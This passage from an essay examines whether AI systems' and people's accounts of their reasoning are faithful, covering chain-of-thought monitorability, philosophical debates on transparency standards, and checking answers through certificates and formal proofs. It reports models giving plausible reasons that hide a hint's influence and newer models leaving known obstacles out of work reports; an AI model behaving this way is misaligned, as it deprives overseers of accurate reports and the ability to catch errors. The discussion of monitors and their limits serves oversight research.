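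Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A doctor who relied on deletion alone would wrongly conclude that the letter had no influence. To detect that influence, she would have to delete both mentions together, which she would think of only if she already suspected the letter.

The third measure tests whether the importance scores in an explanation correctly predict how much the answer changes when the input changes, so it is similar to the weight test for GPs. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the setting in which people use the explanation can settle some of this, though not always all.

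Different tests of models' own statements can also give different results. An account that mentions the professor's remark but gets everything else wrong would pass a hint test and do badly on a prediction test. So a rule that an AI's accounts must be faithful 95 times in 100 has no definite meaning unless it specifies the test, and neither does any claim that humans or machines are "more faithful" overall.

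### Faithfulness and monitorability

An overseer who wants to catch errors may care less about whether a chain of thought is faithful than about *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect a given behaviour from a model's chain of thought and actions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that neither property guarantees the other, and they present a case study of each occurring without the other.

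In the first study, models examined 200 pieces of computer code for security flaws. The researchers had some evidence that the written reasoning of one model, DeepSeek-14B, was connected to its answers. When they altered activations associated with spotting a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they made random alterations. They then asked a panel of three OpenAI models to mark each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, given the code, the final answer and the correct answer. The panel was right about 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, whereas marking every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across the three models in the study, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

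According to one of these analyses, hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program set aside too little memory for it. The explanation sounded expert, and the panel accepted it unanimously. Two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops reading at the same character and so gets the same length for the text.

In the second case study, models answered factual questions with and without a hint attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't. But a simple rule using only the final answers did just as well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven different analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. Li and colleagues say these results don't show that the reasoning is unfaithful, so the question remains open.

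Both cases are imperfect illustrations. The first panel was checking whether an analysis was right, which is different from spotting that a model has cheated or followed a hint, and the evidence from the altered activations is modest. The second set of questions was small. But the argument doesn't depend on these cases. A model could give an entirely faithful account in mathematics that nobody at the hospital can follow. It could also give false reasons but happen to mention the referral letter, and a careful reader would still catch the problem. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who go further and argue that monitorability is the property that matters for monitoring a system as it runs.

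Which text the overseer gets also matters, because developers often give outsiders a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the hesitations and changes of direction that a monitor would use to judge how confident the model was, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Even specialists may not get the access they need. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no access to the chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, so it had to compare Astra with an older model instead. A hospital that sees only a summary beside each recommendation therefore can't assume that research on raw chains of thought applies to those summaries.

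### A recent decline

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations jointly described reading models' reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" (Korbak, Balesni et al., *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They called it fragile partly because future models might stop reasoning in text that people can read. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

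Six months later the company reported a substantial decrease. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, a second model, the monitor, reads what Astra wrote and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer, which steps it used to solve a mathematics problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The researchers know the truth in each case, and the score falls if the monitor misses real cases or raises false alarms. The monitor did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought, and this was generally also true when it could see the models' actions.

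Most of the decline occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, except on some tests. In one of these, a health question included the patient's own opinion, which shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. This is nearly the same problem the screening doctor worried about with the referral letter, and it occurred in one of the most capable models available.

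On the same test, however, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. The reasoning therefore became less informative while the answer a patient would read became more candid. A single verdict on whether Astra reports its reasoning better or worse would leave out one of these changes.

Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute measures this by how long a task would take a person, and its results suggest that the limit may have risen about tenfold. This makes METR's experiment less reassuring, because a problem forces a model to write out its reasoning only if it is hard for that model, and fewer problems are hard for each new generation. Slovic's experienced stockbrokers may have become less aware of their own steps in much the same way.

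OpenAI does not think a model that is harder to monitor is necessarily less safe. In its tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, concedes that developers need ways to check a model beyond monitoring its chain of thought. The company has also said it will not let monitoring worsen past some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

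The trend will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI experiments on what drives the trend. Models that are better at predicting text, the basic skill developers train first, can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. Later stages of training can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought looks like, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence. These measures are indirect, but together they led the OpenAI team to expect that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. If that is right, the decline is largely a side effect of developers' efforts to improve models.

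The detailed figures here all concern OpenAI's models, but every developer faces pressure to improve text prediction. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, and asks all the leading companies to publish how much their models can do without a chain of thought.

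OpenAI's next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. According to the company's summary of its tests, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, monitoring the chain of thought works less well on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra in some cases. Both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Someone who read only the report would have no reason to ask about the missing obstacles.

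## The argument for a single standard, and the philosophical objections to it

People and AI systems both give patchy accounts of their own reasoning, so it may seem unfair to demand better accounts only from AI. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) argue that many regulators and researchers apply this double standard. They criticize, among others, a UK House of Lords committee. In 2018 it wanted to keep AI out of decisions that substantially affect people's lives until the systems could fully explain those decisions, a condition that judges, doctors and loan officers have never had to meet.

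Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in numbered steps. In this debate, a decision-maker is transparent to the extent that other people can find out how it reaches its decisions, and opaque to the extent that they can't. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If that is true, nobody should demand more transparency from AI than from people.
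3. So nobody should demand more transparency from AI than from people.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to reject one of them. To show that people are opaque, Zerilli and colleagues use the kind of psychological evidence that Nisbett and Wilson made famous, along with examples from the courts. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, so a large part of some decisions never gets a proper review. The case for the other premise is that people find judges and doctors good enough as they are. Hill objects that this overlooks the greater danger of hidden processes in an AI, which could lead to decisions that no person would make.

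### Explaining conduct by beliefs and aims

Zerilli and colleagues base their view of what counts as a good enough explanation on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move from the *physical stance*, by following the electrons in its circuits, or from the *design stance*, by working through its program. From the *intentional stance*, they would treat the computer as a rational agent that wants to win and knows the rules, and ask what such an agent would do. This is by far the easiest way to predict the move, and Dennett thinks that is reason enough to use it, without settling whether the computer really wants anything.

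People normally explain themselves from the intentional stance. Mary might say she stayed at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Her friends don't ask about her brain states, and as far as Zerilli and colleagues know, nobody has ever required a judge or an official to give that kind of detail. They conclude that AI systems should explain their decisions at the same level as people do, and that more technical detail would often make an explanation less useful. In one of their examples, a car insurer tells a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

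Taken alone, this could justify accepting any plausible explanation. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, adds that an explanation must also help people predict what the system will do, including with new inputs. His example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "it takes snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out the network's calculations, but it helps people predict the classifier's mistakes and shows that its reason is bad. Zerilli wants such explanations to be at least as accurate for prediction as the ones human decision-makers give.

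A single standard of this kind is fairly demanding. It would count against GPT-5.2's explanation in the car dilemma, because that explanation did not predict what the model did when the men and women swapped places. To apply Zerilli's standard to models in general, researchers would have to repeat Mayne and colleagues' prediction test with human experts on the same cases.

Zerilli is mainly concerned with a person who wants to know whether a decision about them was justified. He treats controlling and improving a system as separate goals that may need a deeper explanation. His argument therefore applies better to the patient in the screening service than to the doctor who runs it.

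Zerilli also accepts some explanations that predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose a tool predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in its data, and an explanation attributes the scores to race instead. Zerilli thinks this explanation is somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. In the screening service, an account based on the irregular edge might predict the model's recommendations for years, because women with such edges usually arrive with a letter that mentions cancer. But it would fail for a woman with such an edge whose doctor suspected nothing.

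### Why people ask more of algorithms

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest in *The Human Black-Box* that many people demand more of AI partly because they wrongly think they understand how other people decide. This is a debunking argument, which weakens a demand by tracing it to a mistake.

In three experiments with about 400 online participants each, people rated how well they understood the way a decision-maker does a task, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Some rated their understanding of a human and others their understanding of an algorithm. About half of each group first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker does the task.

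| Task | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants' video interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who had not yet tried to explain the task felt they understood the human much better than the AI. Among those who had tried, both ratings were lower and the gap between them was much smaller.

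Two more experiments, with 400 people each, suggest where the illusion comes from. In one, the researchers told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. When participants then had to explain how a judge does it, the first group's ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points and the second group's by 0.48. When they had to explain how an algorithm does it, the remark made no reliable difference. In the other experiment, some participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, which reduced the fall from 1.06 points to 0.36. People seem to imagine how they would do the task themselves and assume that a human expert does it the same way. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, a series of experiments with 2,699 people, Cadario, Longoni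 and Morewedge also found an illusion of understanding about human medical decisions.

This is good evidence that laypeople overrate their understanding of experts, but weaker evidence for the single-standard view. The participants rated how well they felt they understood a radiologist, and nobody tested whether they could predict her decisions better than an algorithm's. Kandul (2023) points out that understanding how an AI works may or may not help someone predict it, and the same is probably true of people. Hospital managers and regulators may also have better reasons for their demands than these participants had. The illusion could equally support asking more of radiologists, since an overseer who discovers she never understood her staff might reasonably want to examine how they decide.

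### Looking at the design instead

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) reply to Zerilli and colleagues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims sometimes leaves out what matters. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killing 189 people. This crash and another in Ethiopia five months later both began when a single sensor failed (Hamilton 2022, *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia’s final report of Boeing 737 MAX*). The sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air and fed a control system called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down.

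An explanation from the intentional stance would say that MCAS believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. Günther and Kasirzadeh object that an investigator needs to know that the designers had let one faulty sensor cause a disaster. Zerilli and colleagues agree that transparency is desirable, and Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. They conclude that people should, by default, demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans, because engineers can usually examine an algorithm's design more easily than anyone can examine a brain. Engineers can also change the design, which makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, also favour the design stance. They want explanations to cover the goals a system serves and how well it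 serves them, because reasons constructed after a decision risk misleading the public.

Zerilli accepts that a malfunction may call for a much deeper understanding of a system. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, similarly thinks that people don't need to understand a technology completely so long as it works correctly. A single rule can cover both people and machines: look deeper when something has gone wrong and a deeper look is possible. If a radiologist began to miss obvious masses, the screening service would send her for an eye test, however good her reasons sounded. The rule would apply more often to machines because engineers can look inside them more easily.

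This preserves the principle of a single standard, but it doesn't help an overseer who doesn't yet know that something has gone wrong. A model that depends on referral letters can appear to work perfectly, so she would see no malfunction to make her look more closely.

The Boeing case is also an odd basis for demanding better process accounts, because MCAS was conventional control software and engineers could read its design. A description of its own reasoning would not have made it safer. The example therefore supports inspecting machines more than asking them to report on themselves.

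Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is that some networks may have no reasons at the level of beliefs and aims. They imagine an image classifier that detects dogs using a feature such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is a number for the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this formula. Dennett's intentional stance applies only where it helps someone predict behaviour, so if no such belief predicts what the classifier will do, there is nothing to report at that level. A second program might offer an approximate reason, but Günther and Kasirzadeh think that nobody could verify whether it was faithful.

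On Zerilli's view, however, a useful reason doesn't have to match anything inside the system. Nobody can translate the activity of a radiologist's visual system into sentences either, yet "she saw an irregular edge" may still predict what she does next. Researchers can test whether any such description works for a particular network. If none does, Zerilli agrees that people need a design-level explanation, but that may not help much. The formula describes the feature exactly, yet it would not help a doctor guess what the classifier will do with the next image.

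### Reasons that bind the people who give them

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than AI decisions because people tend to live up to the reasons they give. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. So she has a motive to make experience count from then on, even if something else decided the first case. Philosophers use the term *mindshaping* for this process, in which people who describe their own minds also commit themselves to making the description true.

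Peters finds support in follow-ups to the experiment with swapped photographs. When people chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In Strandberg and colleagues' (2018) study of political attitudes, participants rated a policy statement, and the researchers then misled some of them about which side they had taken. Many failed to notice and defended the opposite view. The change in attitude lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the opposite view.

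Peters contrasts this with an AI system that makes decisions while a second program explains them. If the explanation cites a prisoner's age when the system used ethnicity, it will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it, because the second program has no influence on the first. He also warns that people may trust human-style explanations too much, since they are used to hearing reasons from people who try to be consistent.

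He claims only that human accounts are sometimes more transparent, and the experiments support that, but only for later decisions. Someone who defends the wrong face and then comes to prefer it has still given a false account of her first choice. An overseer who wants to know why a radiologist recommended this biopsy can't find out from the radiologist's consistency next month. People also find it hard to control influences they don't know about. A radiologist who sincerely means to go by the edge of the mass may still respond to the letter, because she has never noticed its effect.

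Peters expects the effect to be strongest in fields such as medicine, where colleagues check one another, but the studies of doctors are not encouraging. The GPs in Plymouth had presumably believed for years that they considered a family history of heart disease, yet it detectably influenced few of them. Long careers did not seem to help Slovic's stockbrokers describe how much weight they gave to different factors, either.

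Peters also argues that an expert's hunch can have a sound basis that the expert can no longer describe. A doctor, for example, may have consciously learned a rule, practised it until it became automatic, and then forgotten the reason for it. Peters concedes that prejudices can become automatic in the same way. Like Kahneman and Klein's, this argument supports trusting some experts because of how they learned, whatever the quality of their accounts.

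### Institutions and duties

Institutions often check the decisions people make within them. In Peters's summary, Jocelyn Maclure (2021) argues that legal norms and other social checks on reasoning can make up for the limits of individual minds, and that AI decisions lack this protection.

Zerilli and colleagues had already considered a similar objection. They accept that committee members have to justify their views to each other, but doubt that this makes the justifications good. In a well-known experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger jump the queue for a photocopier if the stranger gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues also think it unfair to compare one machine with a group of people, because a person deciding alone would also be less transparent than the group.

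The experiment provides little evidence about a court or a hospital panel, where members have time to question a bad reason. A stronger reply to Maclure is that a hospital can build checks around an AI too. For example, it could have a radiologist challenge each of the model's recommendations, or give the same images to a different model. If a radiologist's decisions are trustworthy because of such checks, the quality of her own account matters less. Maclure's argument then supports a stricter standard for AI only while AI lacks equivalent checks.

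In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) defend transparency without relying on a comparison between people and machines. They argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty. A parole board that doesn't know what a risk score is based on can't tell whether it has considered the right things. The same would be true if it relied on a colleague's unexplained hunch. Someone can therefore object to opaque AI on this ground without holding it to a higher standard than people.

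It is hard to say how much a decision-maker must understand. A doctor can give a patient proper consideration while relying on a blood test whose chemistry she couldn't explain, if she knows how reliable the test is and when it tends to fail. Supporters of a single standard can say the same about an AI model. Their opponents must then show that reliability isn't enough, or that nobody knows how reliable the model is for patients like this one.

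### From scoring tools to language models

Most of these arguments concern image classifiers and tools that produce risk scores. These systems return a label or a number, and a separate program supplies the reasons. One widely used program, LIME, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. A language model states reasons in its own words, so some of the arguments need revision when applied to it.

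Günther and Kasirzadeh's worry that a system may have no reasons to report is less pressing because treating a language model as though it had beliefs and aims often helps people predict it, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations also help on average. A bigger problem is that language models can give a convincing reason whether or not it influenced their output, as they did when they described images that nobody had given them.

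Peters assumes that the program that explains a decision cannot affect the system that makes it. A language model does both, and any reason it gives becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next answer. If the screening model has just written that it relies on the edge of the mass, that sentence may affect how it treats the next image in the same session. But unless someone saves the text, the effect ends with the session. This may be why GPT-5.2 could cite a principle in one dilemma and break it in the next, since a model that answers two questions in separate runs has no record of its other answer.

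An overseer could supply that record. The hospital could save the reasons the model gives, include them in the model's instructions for later cases, and test whether its recommendations follow them. This would create a version of the self-binding that Peters describes in people, and one that is easier to check. The drawback, which Peters notes for older systems, is that forcing a complex model to follow reasons people can state may sacrifice the accuracy that made it worth using. A model that picks up faint signs across a whole mammogram would have to ignore any it couldn't put into words.

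Language models also cast doubt on two assumptions behind the single-standard view. First, Zerilli thought that people could assume good faith because machine-learning systems were too simple to have deceptive motives. That was reasonable for a tool that assigns risk scores, but it is much less safe for a model that can write an explanation to suit its reader. Second, Zerilli and colleagues allowed that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people, but they saw no similar case for transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that AI had greater potential for it. Researchers can now rerun a model with one line of its input removed, and can record and alter its activations. If they can use these methods to explain a model's answer more reliably than anyone can explain a radiologist's, then by Zerilli and colleagues'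 reasoning an overseer could ask more of the model.

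## When checking the answer is enough: outcomes and certificates

Even if engineers can learn more about a model's reasoning than anyone can learn about a radiologist's, an overseer may not need to know it. Supporters of the single-standard view can argue that people ask how an expert reached an answer mainly because they can't tell whether the answer is right. Someone who can check the answer itself doesn't need the method as evidence, because how an answer was reached doesn't change whether it is correct. This applies equally to people and machines, and it would explain how hospitals have managed for so long with experts who give poor accounts of their own reasoning.

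An overseer can check an answer in two main ways. An *outcome check* tests whether the answer turns out to be true or to work, as when a laboratory examines the tissue from a biopsy. A *certificate* comes with the answer and lets others confirm it without trusting or understanding its source. Certificates have the advantage of working before anyone acts on the answer.

### How certificates work

Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime and offers 83 × 97 as the certificate. Anyone can do the multiplication and see that the claim is true. The person may have found the factors by trying each prime in turn, failing 22 times before reaching 83, or by noticing that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Even if they lie about how they found the factors, the multiplication still proves the claim.

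Computer scientists build some programs on this principle. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with every answer, and a second, much simpler program checks it. Suppose a hospital manager asks whether she can divide her staff into two shifts so that nobody shares a shift with someone they have quarrelled with. If the answer is yes, the program returns the division, and she can check it against her list of quarrels. If the answer is no, it returns a loop of quarrels with an odd number of people in it, such as Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ana. If Ana works early, Ben must work late, so Carla must work early with Ana. Such a loop exists whenever the division is impossible, so the program can always certify its answer. Even if the program contains errors, a wrong answer will fail the check.

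Many problems have a certificate for only one of the possible answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a solution. If the AI highlights a path to the exit, anyone can follow it and confirm the answer, but a highlighted path that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

In mathematics, the certificate can be a *formal proof*, in which every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. If earlier lines establish A and "if A then B", a computer can accept B without understanding what A and B mean. Lean, a language for writing such proofs, dates to 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its small core program, called the kernel, checks each step.

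The philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey explain why this makes the source of a proof unimportant. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) begins with the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a computer that took more than a month to work through 1,834 cases. Nobody could check all that by hand, but Appel and Haken understood exactly what the program did at each step.

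Suppose a neural network that had made no mistakes on any earlier test had judged the same 1,834 cases. Duede and Davey argue that this would not give anyone mathematical knowledge of the theorem, because nobody knows what procedure the network follows. If the network instead produces a formal proof, and a checker that people understand accepts it, people do gain that knowledge, even if the proof is too long for a human to read.

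Duede and Davey apply the same standard to people. In an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge, a mathematical genius gives explanations that nobody can follow. Her colleagues may reasonably believe her because she has been right so often, but Duede and Davey don't count that belief as mathematical knowledge either. A formal proof would presumably solve the problem for her, as it would for the machine.

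### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers. It states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. This matters because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

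The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. At one line a second, a person would need more than six months without sleep to read it. The day after the proof's release, the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified in a joint announcement that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the announcement.

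Alpöge published a short history of the work. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news page, his four-page note describes serious work starting on 6 October and a breakthrough on 15 November, when he and Claude combined several methods. He also admits that he doesn't fully understand some of the methods, which lie outside his field. The checkers didn't need any of this, and the certification would still stand if Alpöge had invented the whole story.

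They did need to look beyond the kernel, because Lean's guarantee is limited. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three gaps. A file can include an added axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it. It can also contain a placeholder for a missing step, or a shortcut that leaves part of the checking to other software. Finally, the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the conjecture named in the title.

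Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without error and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He also ran separate checkers, and one accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. Mint reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

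The communities used two independent tools to check that the statement proved matched Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, as ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性* describes. Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This is a sensible precaution, because a subtly wrong version would probably fail to yield them.

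The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. None of these conditions concerns how the solver found the proof.

### What the Fields medallists want

Two months earlier, after AI had solved several other major problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem nearly always had new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true-or-false verdicts so quickly that nobody develops the ideas.

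The medallists complain that a correct answer can be less than what mathematicians wanted. They don't doubt that AI can solve major problems, and their statement gives no reason to distrust formal checking. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) explain the complaint using two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof conveys why the theorem is true, in ideas that mathematicians can share and reuse. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one, and De Toffoli and Duede think a real solution needs both.

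Neither of these is a process account. An intelligible proof is a justification people can follow, and it doesn't have to match how anyone found the result. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, and a faithful record of that search might be much harder to learn from than a clear proof written afterwards. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has already drafted an explanation of the methods in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So the medallists' statement is a good argument for demanding better justifications from AI, but a weak one for demanding more faithful process accounts.

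Credit is an exception. The medallists also worry about plagiarism and about rushed solutions that don't cite earlier work. Checking a proof can't settle whether it drew on someone else's ideas. This applies equally to human mathematicians and AI.

Not all mathematicians share the medallists' concern. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. No one can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that took decades and runs to thousands of pages. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

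### Science and medicine without explanations

Formal proof is an unusually good certificate, and most sciences have nothing like it. Those sciences can still use opaque AI safely if they take only suggestions from it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede applies Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification to neural networks, with two examples.

In the first, researchers studying knots trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of its geometry. The network was correct about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the signature and the geometry were probably connected. The researchers then found the three measurements that mattered most to the predictions. Mathematicians used these to guess a formula, found counterexamples and corrected it. They then proved a theorem, and the proof doesn't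 depend on the network.

In the second, a network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory, on the same scale as the breast specialists' scores, where 0.5 is guessing. Scientists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three quantities that explained nearly all of the variation in the predictions. They could then defend an improved theory on ordinary scientific grounds, regardless of what had happened inside the network.

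Duede limits this argument to cases where someone will justify the result by other means. He thinks a network's opacity is a real problem when its output is itself the finding or the basis for a high-stakes decision, as in medical diagnosis. He also thinks a network's accuracy on earlier cases usually falls short of the justification scientists expect.

But doctors often settle for less than that. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They have also trusted plausible explanations that were wrong. For many years surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop it coming back, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*,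 a review from 2025, quotes an argument that much of medicine already relies on opaque judgement, and that rigorous tests of what works are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain it.

This is a strong argument against refusing to use a well-tested model merely because nobody can explain it. However, an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's recommendations depend on the images and records it receives. The review also quotes a reply that a model's performance can change severely even between two hospitals in the same city. A trial therefore supports the model under the trial's conditions, and somebody has to notice when those conditions change.

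### Verifying a single decision

Fok and Weld argue that when an AI system explains its advice, the explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the advice. They consider the explanation's faithfulness largely irrelevant.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier papers, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and answering trivia questions. In five of these tests, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 others, the explanation didn't allow verification and the combination had no such advantage. In the remaining three, the combination did better even though the explanation didn't allow verification, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and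 Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if faithful-looking explanations generally help people make decisions.

A short calculation shows why verification is so valuable. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, accepts it if it is, and otherwise solves the problem alone. If the AI is right with probability a, and the person alone is right with probability h, then:

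accuracy together = a + (1 − a) × h

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%. If the person can check the AI's answers, together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. Even an AI that is usually wrong can help if its answers are easy to check, and nobody needs to know how it produces the right ones. Anyone who followed this AI's advice without being able to check it would do far worse than by ignoring it.

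People often reach an answer by fast intuition and then construct a slower argument for it. Fok and Weld accept that such an argument doesn't faithfully describe how the person found the answer, but it serves its purpose if a colleague can use it to verify the answer. By contrast, a complete list of a large model's numerical weights would be faithful, but no doctor could use it to check a diagnosis.

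They restrict this claim to isolated decisions. They think faithful explanations may well help developers find faults in a model, auditors examine it, and users learn over time what it can do. Their argument applies to a radiologist deciding whether to accept one recommendation, but not to the doctor who runs the screening service and wants to know what the model will do with the next thousand women.

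### Where checking the answer falls short

For most professional judgements, nobody knows how to write a certificate. A parole board can't attach a proof that a prisoner will not reoffend, and even the outcome is poor evidence about a single decision. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, one of whom repays while the other defaults. Neither outcome settles whether approving both loans was sensible. Overseers can reduce this uncertainty by examining many similar cases, if they have enough of them.

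Without a certificate, an expert can judge the quality of the work directly, but this takes a lot of effort. Suppose a research group wants to know whether an AI model can do its analysts' work. It could give the model tasks its staff have already done and ask a senior analyst to grade each report against the standard she expects of an employee. She would have to check the data, redo some of the calculations and judge whether the report picks out the findings that matter. A benchmark (a standard test with fixed answers) would take much less effort, but two models with the same score could still differ a great deal on work like this.

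The group could leave the grading to another model, but that model might give higher grades to work that resembles its own. An organisation that uses AI to save its experts' time may therefore need them to spend much of that time checking the output. Still, hand grading checks the answer itself, so it doesn't require a process account.

Such an account could still make grading easier. It can be hard to tell from a finished report that its author tried only one approach, and a grader who knew this would look harder for alternatives. A manager would want to know the same about a junior researcher's report.

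Outcomes can also come too late. In a large trial of beta-carotene and retinol, two supplements that researchers hoped would prevent lung cancer, participants who took them developed more lung cancer than those who didn't. The outcome check worked, and the researchers stopped the trial early, but the information came too late for some participants.

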